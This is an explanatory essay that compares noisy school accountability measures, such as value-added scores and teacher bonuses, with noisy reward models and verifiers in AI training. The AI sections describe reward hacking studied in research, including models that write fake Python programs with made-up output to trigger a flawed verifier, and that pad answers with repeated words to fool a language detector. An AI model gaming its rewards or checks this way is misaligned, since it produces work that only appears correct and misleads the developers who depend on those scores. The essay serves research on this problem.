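In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, Kane and Staiger found that small schools in North Carolina were more likely than large ones to be singled out for both very good and very poor results. From 1997, the state honoured the 25 schools whose students had made the largest average gains. Over four years, 27.7% of the smallest tenth of elementary schools made the list at least once, and they were 23 times as likely to do so as the largest tenth. The state also sent assistance teams to schools with very poor results, and all but one of the elementary schools that got a team were in the smallest 40%.

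Small schools were no better or worse on average than large ones. But the variance of their gains in mathematics was more than four times that of the largest schools, mainly because an average over fewer children is noisier.

A fourfold difference in variance is only a twofold difference in standard deviation, but its effect grows as the cutoff rises. Suppose both groups of schools have the same average score and their scores follow bell curves. If the cutoff is two of the large schools' standard deviations above average, 16% of small schools and 2.3% of large ones will exceed it, a ratio of about seven. If it is three of those standard deviations above average, the figures are 6.7% and 0.13%, a ratio of about fifty.

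Noise has the opposite effect when most schools would otherwise meet the standard. To win an award in California, a school had to improve enough both overall and within each sufficiently large ethnic or low-income group. Most schools were beating their targets, so random swings mostly made them lose awards, and a school with more groups had more chances to fail. Kane and Staiger compare the rule to making a school flip a coin for each group and get heads every time. Among the smallest fifth of elementary schools, diverse ones won awards little more than half as often as homogeneous ones, even though their scores had grown slightly more.

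A leaderboard that mixed AI models tested on 50 prompts with models tested on 5,000 would have the same fault. Developers can easily avoid it by giving every model the same prompts. The fault is harder to avoid when choosing between responses, because a reward model may score some kinds of response less consistently than others, and its errors are harder to count than a school's students.

### The optimizer's curse

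Selection makes the winner look better than it is even when all the scores are equally noisy. Suppose a developer draws 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score from a reward model with a reliability of 0.53. Because scores contain noise as well as true quality, their standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{0.53}\approx1.37$ times that of true quality. The highest of 16 independent draws from a bell curve averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score averages about 1.77 × 1.37 = 2.43 standard deviations of true quality above the mean.

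On average, a response's true quality is its score multiplied by the reliability. The winning response scored 2.43 above average, so its true quality should average 0.53 × 2.43 = 1.29 above average. The developer gets a real improvement, but only about half of what the score suggests. A perfect scorer would have found a response 1.77 above average.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The optimizer's curse*, an article about business decisions. In their example, as the reference page *Optimizer's curse* quotes it, someone chooses between three options that are all worth exactly zero. The estimate of each option's value is right on average, with an error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so selecting it introduces an upward bias and an expected disappointment of 0.85.

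The disappointment grows with the number of options:

| Responses drawn | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.41 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 2.43 | 1.29 | 1.14 |
| 100 | 3.44 | 1.83 | 1.62 |
| 1,000 | 4.45 | 2.36 | 2.09 |

But the winner's true quality grows as well. If noise is independent of quality and follows a bell curve, a higher score always means a higher expected quality, so drawing more responses never makes the winner worse on average. Shrinkage, which pulls scores toward the average, can correct the estimate of the winner's quality, but it won't change which response wins if every score is equally reliable.

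### When more selection makes things worse

The winner's true quality can fall as selection gets stronger if the largest errors are more common than in a bell curve. Suppose the reward model in the example has a bug that adds 100 points to one response in 10,000, regardless of its quality. With 16 draws, the bug hardly ever matters. With 1,000 draws, the winner's average true quality is 2.14, a little below the 2.36 it would be without the bug. With 10,000 draws, there is a 63% chance that at least one response gets the bonus, and the winner is then one of those responses and probably mediocre. Overall, the winner's average true quality falls to about 1.2.

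Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out the general conditions. They write the proxy reward, the score used for selection, as true quality plus error, and they call an error heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,P(\text{error}>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every }t>0$$

If the error is independent of quality and has a thin enough tail, as a bell curve does, then raising the score required for selection raises expected quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit. An extremely high score then most likely comes from high quality and a positive error together. If the error is independent of quality but its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, an extremely high score most likely comes from one enormous error. The developer then learns almost nothing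 about quality from the score, and as the required score rises, the expected quality of the selected response approaches that of an average response.

The usual penalty for drifting from a reference model doesn't solve this problem. A policy can greatly raise its average score by producing a hugely overrated response slightly more often, and the penalty stays small because the policy's behaviour has hardly changed.

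Errors with thin tails can also do harm if they are related to quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the scorer is right on average at every level of quality. Quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer is exact for responses more than one standard deviation from average. For responses closer to average, it makes errors with a standard deviation of 2. Like small schools, these middling responses have noisier scores, so they soon outnumber the excellent ones among the highest scorers. The average true quality of responses that score above 1 is 0.74, but for those that score above 3 it is only 0.34. Kwa and colleagues state that this average tends to 0 as the threshold keeps rising, but the limit appears to be 1, because the best of the middling responses need the smallest errors to reach a very high score. Their main point still holds, since unbiased errors make stronger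 selection yield worse responses over a wide range of thresholds.

True quality usually changes in a simpler way than it does in the example. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The example must violate at least one of those conditions.

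### The rise and fall of true reward

The best-known demonstration of a rise followed by a fall is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). Paying people to judge enough responses would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, which they called the "gold" reward, as the truth.

The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy against each small model's score, the proxy reward, by best-of-*n* or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the reference reward.

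They measured how far the policy had moved with the distance $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the same divergence from the starting policy that the drift penalty uses. For best-of-*n* it is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so 16 responses give a distance of 1.4 and 1,000 give 2.4. Two curves fitted the reference reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

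The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results only up to *n* = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

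A policy is much less likely to pass the peak of the curve through best-of-*n* than through training. If the peak were at 1,000 responses, best-of-*n* would need about 50 billion to lose the whole gain, because distance from the starting policy grows slowly with *n*. In reinforcement learning without a drift penalty, that distance grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.

The optimizer's curse can't explain the fall, because under independent, bell-shaped noise, true quality would rise almost in a straight line with *d*, only more slowly than the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues therefore link the shortfall in $\alpha$ to ordinary noise and suspect that $\beta$ mostly reflects responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy might keep rewarding length well after it stopped helping.

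Kwa and colleagues instead looked for heavy tails in the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model. Most of the distributions were close to a bell curve, though one was ambiguous, so they concluded that the fall probably came from errors related to quality. This is suggestive, but a sample of that size could easily miss an error that affects one text in a million, and they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

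Larger proxies and more training data both raised the peak reference reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one. Adding a drift penalty had the same effect on the reference reward as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

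The experiment's main limitation is that it used another reward model, a large one, as the standard of true quality. Any error that the large model shared with the small models trained to imitate it counted as quality, so the results probably understate how far people's judgements would have fallen.

Similar patterns appeared in later experiments with newer models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to results from methods such as direct preference optimisation, which have no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as the reference. A quadratic in *d* fitted about as well, so the fit is only weak evidence for the exact formula.

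Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter reference model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain in reference reward grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where *M* is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, 500 times as much data would raise the peak by only about 40%. This curve fit the results excellently, but for the smallest proxies a curve in $\log M$ fit equally well. Aouad and colleagues compare the task to using noisy comparisons to pick the highest of many draws from a bell curve, which is nearly the best-of-16 example.

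### Equal accuracy, different results

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on test data would hold up equally well under optimisation. Later results are less encouraging. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data but reversed a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the reference, with the other nine as proxies, and selected the best of 1,280 responses.

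More accurate proxies tended to achieve a larger share of the possible gain, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-*n* and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. But proxies with similar accuracy could produce quite different results. The reference model's reward hardly fell as selection got stronger if that model had been trained on unaltered labels, but it fell under nearly every proxy if 15% of the training labels had been reversed.

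For example, the imaginary bug affects one response in 10,000, so it changes pairwise accuracy by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, yet it more than halves the true quality of the response with the highest score out of 10,000. This happens because accuracy counts every pair equally, while strong selection depends almost entirely on the few responses with the highest scores.

Accuracy also ignores the size of errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) studies the best possible policy under a drift penalty of strength $\tau$. This policy multiplies the relative probability of each response by $e^{r/\tau}$, where *r* is the response's reward. If the reward model overrates a response by 2 points, that response becomes about 7 times as likely as it should be, relative to correctly scored ones, when $\tau$ is 1, and about 55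 times as likely when $\tau$ is 0.5. A reward model can rank nearly every pair correctly and still make errors of this size, because its training data record which response people preferred but not by how much.

(The opposite problem exists too. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that an accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if it gives the policy's responses nearly equal scores.)

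Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest a more direct test than accuracy. The developer draws responses from the starting model, scores them with both the proxy and a trusted reference, and calculates, without any training, how much reference reward the policy would gain from optimising the proxy. But the test can only detect errors that occur in the sample, so with 1,000 responses it would miss the imaginary bug about nine times in ten.

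## How noise affects learning from scores

Selection chooses among existing teachers or responses, whereas bonuses and training are meant to change how teachers teach and how a policy responds. A teacher who thinks her score is mostly luck may decide that trying to raise it isn't worth the effort, but the training algorithm adjusts a policy after every batch of scores, whether or not the scores were right.

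### A bonus that depends partly on luck

Suppose a district pays a bonus to every teacher whose value-added score is above a cutoff *c*. If a teacher's true effect is *T* and the error follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma_E$, then

$$P(\text{bonus})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{T-c}{\sigma_E}\right),\qquad \frac{dP}{dT}=\frac{1}{\sigma_E}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{T-c}{\sigma_E}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point and $\phi$ is the curve's height there. The second expression is the incentive, the amount by which slightly better teaching raises her chance of the bonus. Noise can make it small but never negative, so she cannot gain by teaching worse.

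In the earlier example, one-year scores had an error of 0.14. A teacher at the cutoff who raises her true effect by 0.05 improves her chance of a bonus from 50% to 64%. With an error of 0.08, the same improvement would take her to 73%. With no error, the improvement would guarantee the bonus.

For teachers far from the cutoff, noise instead strengthens the incentive to improve. A teacher who is 0.20 below the cutoff and improves by 0.05 raises their chance of a bonus from 8% to 14% when the error is 0.14, but only from 0.6% to 3% when it is 0.08. A noisy bonus therefore gives a weaker incentive to more teachers than a precise one does.

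A district could instead pay a fixed amount per point of value-added. Each point of real improvement would then raise a teacher's expected pay by the same amount, however noisy the score, because luck would average out. But teachers' actual pay would still vary with luck, and to limit this, the district would have to pay less per point.

All of this assumes that the error doesn't depend on how she teaches. If she can raise her score in ways that don't help her students, the bonus may redirect her effort, but random error isn't the cause.

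### Award schemes in Houston and Nashville

Noise can also weaken a bonus by making last year's score a poor guide to this year's chances. Brehm, Imberman and Lovenheim (2017), in *Achievement Effects of Individual Performance Incentives in a Teacher Merit Pay Tournament*, modelled a teacher who is unsure of her own ability and revises her opinion after each score:

$$a_2=a_1+\lambda\,(V_1-a_1)$$

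Here $a_1$ is the teacher's first estimate of her ability, $V_1$ is her score, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives the score. If $\lambda$ is high, a teacher who scored near the cutoff expects to be near it again, so she should try harder the next year. The published version predicts the most effort slightly above the cutoff, where a teacher has an award she could lose. If scores are nearly all noise, $\lambda$ should be close to zero and a near miss should not change her effort.

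They tested this on Houston's award scheme, which ranked teachers in grades 3 to 8 by EVAAS scores in each subject. Teachers in the top half received an award, and those in the top quarter received twice as much. According to the 2015 working paper, the largest individual award in 2008–09 was $7,700, when a new teacher's base salary was about $44,000.

Brehm and colleagues fitted a smooth curve relating teachers' distance from a cutoff to their next students' test scores, leaving out the teachers close to it. On average, the students of those close teachers did no better than the curve predicted. With the middle of three definitions of "close", the researchers could rule out an average gain of more than 1% of a standard deviation in student scores. The one consistent exception was science at the higher cutoff, where the gain was about 2%.

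Brehm and colleagues think the likely reason is that the scores were too noisy to be useful feedback. They conclude that $\lambda$ was close to zero because only 29% of scores stayed in the same fifth of the ranking the next year. That conclusion seems too strong. Pure luck would give 20%, and for scores that follow a bell curve, 29% corresponds to a year-to-year correlation of about 0.4, which is ordinary for value-added. But the explanation may still hold for teachers near the middle. At that correlation, a teacher in the middle fifth has only a 22% chance of being there again the next year, so she learns almost nothing from her score about whether she will be close to a cutoff.

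The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the scheme made all teachers work harder. An experiment in Nashville tested this by choosing at random which teachers could earn bonuses based on their value-added rank. Brehm and colleagues report that students of the eligible teachers showed no extra growth in test scores. Vanderbilt University's *team incentives alone do not boost student performance* (2013) reports the same Nashville result and describes another experiment, in which bonuses for teams of teachers had no significant effect on achievement in either of its two years.

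Neither experiment varied the amount of noise, so their results don't show that noise was the reason. Teachers may already have been working as hard as they could, or may not have known how to raise scores. Teachers do respond to some bonuses. Imberman and Lovenheim found that Houston's high-school teachers, who earned awards as groups, responded when the groups were small. A group's score contains less noise than one teacher's, but in a large group each teacher can leave the work to colleagues. Loyalka's *Pay by Design* describes an experiment in China in which teachers whose bonuses depended on a fairly complicated percentile formula outperformed those whose bonuses depended on simple class averages or gains.

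### The signal left in a noisy verifier

A verifier can make two kinds of mistake. Its false positive rate, $\rho_{FP}$, is the share of wrong responses that it accepts, and its false negative rate, $\rho_{FN}$, is the share of correct responses that it rejects. If an accepted response earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0, a correct response earns $1-\rho_{FN}$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho_{FP}$. The difference is the signal the policy can learn from:

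$$J=(1-\rho_{FN})-\rho_{FP}=1-\rho_{FP}-\rho_{FN}$$

Statisticians call this Youden's index. A perfect verifier has a *J* of 1, a coin flip has a *J* of 0, and a verifier that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones has a negative *J*.

Many developers now train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which doesn't need a second model to predict rewards. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each response's reward with the others':

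$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{sd}(r)}$$

The result, the "advantage", determines how much more or less likely the algorithm makes that response.

Suppose a policy writes ten responses, four of them correct, and the verifier has a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, so *J* is 0.7. The average reward is 0.8 for correct responses, 0.1 for wrong ones, and 0.38 for the whole group. Before rewards are divided by the standard deviation, correct responses are 0.42 above the group average and wrong ones are 0.28 below it. With a perfect verifier, they would be 0.60 above and 0.40 below. The noisy verifier gives 0.7 times as much signal in the same direction.

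Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies over a whole training run. If *p* is the policy's probability of giving a wrong answer, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so *J* decides the direction. Above zero, wrong answers gradually disappear and noise affects only how long this takes. At zero, the policy drifts without improving. Below zero, wrong answers take over. (A policy that never solves a problem has a *p* of exactly 1 and stays there, because training can only strengthen correct answers that it sometimes gives.)

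Learning can take a very long time. With a perfect verifier, *p* eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, so cutting the remaining mistakes to a hundredth takes ten times as long. If the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers, *p* eventually falls only in proportion to $1/t$, and the same reduction takes a hundred times as long.

Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python programs under different amounts of random noise. Its accuracy on new problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative. In runs of practical length, noise affected the model's score at the end of training as well as how fast it learned. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model scored 20.8 after training with clean rewards. With *J* at 0.3, it scored 16.0 if most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 if most were false positives. They add that when developers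 also penalise drift from a reference model, under the theory noise should lower the final accuracy, so longer training may not close the gap.

### Training on flipped marks

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) found striking evidence that policies tolerate noise. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of them, so that wrong answers to those problems were rewarded. With 40% of the problems reversed, *J* is only 0.2, yet accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with a peak of 75.9% with clean rewards. Training failed when 50% were reversed, which makes *J* zero.

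In another experiment, they rewarded the same model for using phrases such as "First, I need to", without checking its answers, and its accuracy still peaked at 70.2% before declining. This suggests that much of the improvement came from bringing out abilities the model already had, which may require very little information from the reward.

Noise harms other models more. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when 30% of questions were reversed, although *J* was 0.4, which in theory should only slow learning. In another study they review, independent random flips reduced performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending strongly on the model. Some of that loss may be due to the training set-up, because restoring a standard limit on the size of each update recovered about 6 points in a short test.

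Lv and colleagues also trained policies on open-ended questions, using learned reward models of different accuracy. The policy trained with a reward model of 85% pairwise accuracy was only slightly better than the one trained at 75%, winning by a net 4% of head-to-head comparisons. The policy trained at 65% was much worse. By the earlier conversion, these accuracies correspond to reliabilities of about 0.79, 0.50 and 0.21. But the runs lasted only 200 steps, so the policies had little time to learn to exploit the reward models' errors.

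### Errors in whole groups and in single responses

Two verifiers with the same *J* can have different effects if their errors are grouped differently. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems, with a group of 16 responses per problem and three unit tests for each response. In some runs, they randomly chose groups and reversed every test result in them. In others, they applied the same rate of reversal to each response separately.

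The main measure was the average share of tests passed on 90 validation problems, with a small penalty for responses that contained no code. Towards the end of training it was 0.890 with clean rewards. Reversing whole groups had these effects:

| Share of groups reversed | Change from clean training, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
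| 30% | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

Up to 20%, the estimated loss was less than 1 point, but the intervals include losses of nearly 3 points or more. The intervals account for variation between training runs but not for the choice of 90 problems.

Reversing single responses did more damage than reversing whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the policy's best score was 0.864 with single responses reversed, 0.891 with whole groups reversed, and 0.900 with clean training. A second model, GLM4 9B, showed a similar gap. Most of these comparisons used only one or two runs per setting, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

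Whole-group errors are fairly mild because of how the advantage is calculated. Reversing every mark in a group replaces each reward *r* with $1-r$. This also reverses the group average and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so every advantage keeps its size and changes sign. If this happens to 20% of groups, the policy takes four steps in the right direction for each step in the wrong direction, and its average progress is 0.6 of the normal amount, which is also the value of *J*.

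Single-response errors give the same *J*, but they create differences between responses that should score the same. Suppose all 16 responses in a group are correct. The clean advantages are all zero, so the policy should learn nothing from the group. Reversing every mark leaves the advantages at zero. But if each mark has a separate 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 81%. When exactly one mark is wrong, that response gets an advantage of about −3.9 and the other 15 get about +0.26 each, so the algorithm strongly discourages a correct answer. As the policy improves, more of its groups are entirely correct, so more of its updates are noise of this kind.

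These mistaken updates should eventually cancel out. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simpler training algorithm, that reward noise with an average of zero doesn't change the expected direction of an update. It also proves that the variance added by the noise shrinks as the policy produces more responses. Lv and colleagues asserted that reversing single marks would slow training but hardly affect the final result. Plesner and colleagues' runs may have ended before the errors had cancelled.

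An error shared by a whole group harms a policy less than it harms a teacher. If a judge adds the same amount to all 16 rewards for a prompt, subtracting their average removes the error. A shock that affects a whole classroom, however, directly changes the teacher's value-added score.

### Five scores a year or a hundred thousand

Teachers and policies differ even more in how many scores they receive. An elementary teacher in Houston received at most five value-added scores a year, one per subject, while a fairly small training run can use more than 100,000 rewards. If noise reduces the signal to a fraction *J* of its normal size and leaves the spread of the updates about the same, a policy needs roughly $1/J^2$ times as many responses to find the right direction equally well. That is about twice as many at a *J* of 0.7 and 25 times as many at 0.2. Developers can often generate that many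 responses, but a teacher whose scores were that noisy would need decades to receive enough of them.

The teacher also has other reasons to teach well and other evidence about how she is doing, so she can ignore a score she doesn't trust. During this stage of training, the policy usually learns only from the rewards and any penalty for drift.

The large number of scores is a disadvantage when errors are systematic. A teacher might never notice that her district's test rewards some odd habit. But if a reward model rewards an odd habit that appears in one of every hundred responses from a policy, the habit will appear about a thousand times in 100,000 responses, and each time the algorithm can make it a little more common.

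### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the harm from a verifier's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the policy can find and reproduce them. Random errors mostly delay learning, although they can also lower the final accuracy. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this most clearly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They planted different errors in an otherwise perfect verifier, trained two models to solve decimal addition and subtraction problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and tested them on 500 new problems.

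| Error planted in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy | OLMo3-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
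| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The models had scored 20.6% and 16.2% before training, so the "python" error left both much worse than they started. The pattern was the same across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

The two keywords had such different effects because the models also changed the rest of their answers to fit the keyword. With "Certainly", Qwen opened its response with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Soon nearly every response earned the reward, so all the advantages were close to zero and learning stalled. With "python", Qwen wrote what looked like a Python program and a made-up output instead of working out the answer.

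Egashira and colleagues summarised this with a trigger's "conditional advantage", the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to responses containing it. They used 51 three-word phrases as triggers, one per training run. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse, and common phrases with a positive one tended to make accuracy level off too early. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage usually did no harm, because they died out before the policy learned to exploit them. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14. But "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of responses at the start of training and led to a final accuracy of about 2%, while "let me verify" appeared in 5.9% and led to a final accuracy of about 89%.

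A verifier's initial *J* would not have predicted these results. The "python" error never causes the verifier to reject a correct answer, so *J* cannot fall below zero, and Rad and colleagues' equation predicts that the policy will at worst fail to improve. But the equation assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to pass. Here the verifier mistakenly rewarded only one habit, which the policy could learn more easily than arithmetic.

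Egashira and colleagues also saw the reverse, using a verifier that rejected every answer in English. At first, nearly all the correct answers were in English, so *J* started close to zero. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo also improved, after filling its responses with repeated English words that caused the language detector to misclassify them.

Fewer verifier errors can still lead to a less accurate model. When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, it made fewer errors at the start of training than when it accepted them on both sides, but the trained models were less accurate. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided error pushed the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate the answer.

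Whether an error is exploitable also depends on the policy. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" in this task, so it learned as if the verifier were perfect. A loophole also has to work consistently enough to be exploited. When the "python" trigger worked only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. When it worked half the time, the models stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally.

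Errors that persist but can't be triggered have milder effects. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers, so the same questions were marked wrongly every time. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were replaced and by 9.8 points when all were. Plesner and colleagues' experiments did not cover such errors, because they chose new groups to reverse each time a problem came up. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) quotes their warning that real verifiers have "asymmetric errors and persistent biases".

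## Gaming by teachers and by trained models

Egashira and colleagues knew what their policies might exploit because they had introduced the errors themselves. School districts and AI developers usually find out where a test or a judge is weak only after scores have risen more than the quality they are meant to measure.

The American social scientist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that such gaming is normal. According to Campbell's law, the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to track. In an early experiment in Texarkana, private contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test.

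### Four ways to raise a score

A teacher under pressure to raise test scores can teach more, or better, so that her students know more of the whole subject. She can also reallocate time from untested material to tested material. She can coach her students on quirks of the test, such as the wording of its problems. Or she can cheat, for instance by correcting their answers after they leave the room.

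Better teaching is the only clearly good way to raise test scores. With reallocation, children learn some material at the expense of other material, so its value depends on which material matters more. Children learn nothing from cheating and little from coaching that they can use outside the test.

Reallocation doesn't require any dishonesty, as a standard economic model of incentives shows. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, apply the model to AI benchmarks, with the developer in the teacher's place. In its simplest form, each kind of effort improves one skill. If skill *k* has weight $v_k$ in the total score, and effort $a_k$ on it costs $\tfrac12 c_k a_k^2$, then someone who wants the best score for the least trouble chooses

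$$a_k=\frac{v_k}{c_k}$$

A skill that the test omits has a weight of zero, so the teacher puts no effort into it. Among skills with equal weight, the teacher puts the most effort into the one that is easiest to improve. The formula doesn't include how much each skill is worth to the student. It also doesn't include random error, so a perfectly precise test would distort effort just as much.

### Uneven gains in Chicago

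From 1996, Chicago attached consequences to a multiple-choice exam, the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. The district put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its students met national norms in reading. Students in grades 3, 6 and 8 had to reach minimum scores to move up to the next grade. These rules used students' score levels rather than value-added, so Chicago's experience is evidence about test-based accountability in general.

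In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (working paper 2002, journal article 2005), Jacob compared students' scores with the trend before the policy. By 2000, scores were about 0.30 standard deviations above that trend in mathematics and 0.20 in reading. Other large Midwestern cities had no similar rise.

To investigate the gains, Jacob compared students who answered identical questions in 1994, 1996 and 1998. The share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic mathematics, such as computation, and by 1.7 points on more complex skills, such as estimation and interpreting data. It rose by 5.7 points on computation with fractions and hardly at all on multi-step word problems. The model predicts this pattern if basic skills are easier to teach or make up more of the test.

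In reading, the gains were similar for every type of question but larger near the end of the exam, at 6.7 points on the last fifth of the questions compared with 3.6 on the first fifth. Jacob attributes this to students concentrating for longer, which isn't gaming but could raise scores without any improvement in reading.

Mathematics and reading scores also rose two to four times as much as scores in science and social studies, which didn't count. Scores in those two subjects still rose, although the model, taken literally, predicts that teachers would have abandoned them. Schools also changed who took the test. The share of students in special education, many of whose scores didn't count, rose from 11.6% to 13.9%.

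A value-added system would have weakened that last incentive, because it compares a struggling student's score with a low predicted score rather than a national norm. It would not have discouraged drilling on computation.

### Score inflation and the second test

If students have learned more mathematics, they should also do better on a different mathematics test. Score inflation is the part of a gain on one test that doesn't carry over to another test of the same subject.

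In research published in 1991, Daniel Koretz and colleagues studied a district that had replaced one high-stakes test with another. Third-grade mathematics results fell by about half a school year when the new test arrived, then recovered within four years. The researchers then gave a sample of students the old test, which teachers no longer prepared them for, and results were about half a school year lower than they had been. Teachers had apparently stopped preparing students for the old test and started preparing them for the new one. Koretz and Sheila Barron later found that Kentucky's mathematics gains were roughly four times as large on the state's own high-stakes test as on a low-stakes federal one. These studies, like the Chicago one, concerned accountability in general, not value-added scores in particular.

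Chicago's students also took a test set by the state of Illinois. Jacob found no jump in those scores when the policy began, and estimates that allowed for earlier trends were slightly negative. But this comparison probably makes the policy look worse than it was. The state test had carried stakes before 1996, since newspapers used it to compare schools and Illinois used it to put weak schools on a watch list. If schools had been coaching for the state test and switched to coaching for the Iowa test, state scores would have lost some of their earlier inflation, which could have hidden real gains in learning.

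A little algebra shows what a second test can reveal. Let *L* be real learning, and let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the parts of the gains on the two tests that come from anything else. Then

$$G_1-G_2=(L+q_1)-(L+q_2)=q_1-q_2$$

The difference equals the inflation on the first test only if the second has none. If a trick raises both scores equally, the difference is zero however large the inflation is. Both of Chicago's tests were timed and multiple-choice, so skill at eliminating wrong options would have raised both scores. The difference can also overstate inflation, because children may not try as hard on a test that doesn't count.

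### Inflation inside a value-added score

Fewer studies examine gaming under value-added itself. A related case is the Teacher Advancement Program, which offered training and paid bonuses of up to $12,000 based on students' score gains. According to *Do High-Stakes Tests Improve Learning?* in Issues in Science and Technology, one evaluation found no significant effect on the high-stakes tests. Another found a gain of one to two points on a low-stakes mathematics test in grades 2 to 5, but no such gain in grades 6 to 10. Neither result looks like score inflation, though the first suggests there was little gain that could have been inflated.

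Gaming could also go undetected in ordinary value-added data. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that teachers' effects may vary across test questions partly because teachers shift instruction towards skills that are easier to improve. Differences in teachers' strengths would produce the same pattern, and test data alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

In value-added models, unlike reward models, this year's inflated score becomes next year's baseline. Suppose a fourth-grade teacher's coaching raises her class's scores by 0.20 standard deviations, and the effect has vanished a year later. With a coefficient of 0.7 on earlier scores, the regression will predict fifth-grade scores that are 0.14 too high, so the fifth-grade teacher's value-added score will be 0.14 too low. That is almost one standard deviation of true teacher effects in the earlier example. She can make up the loss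 by coaching too. If every teacher in the state inflated scores by the same amount every year, no teacher's value-added score would change, and nobody could detect the inflation from those scores.

### Altered answer sheets

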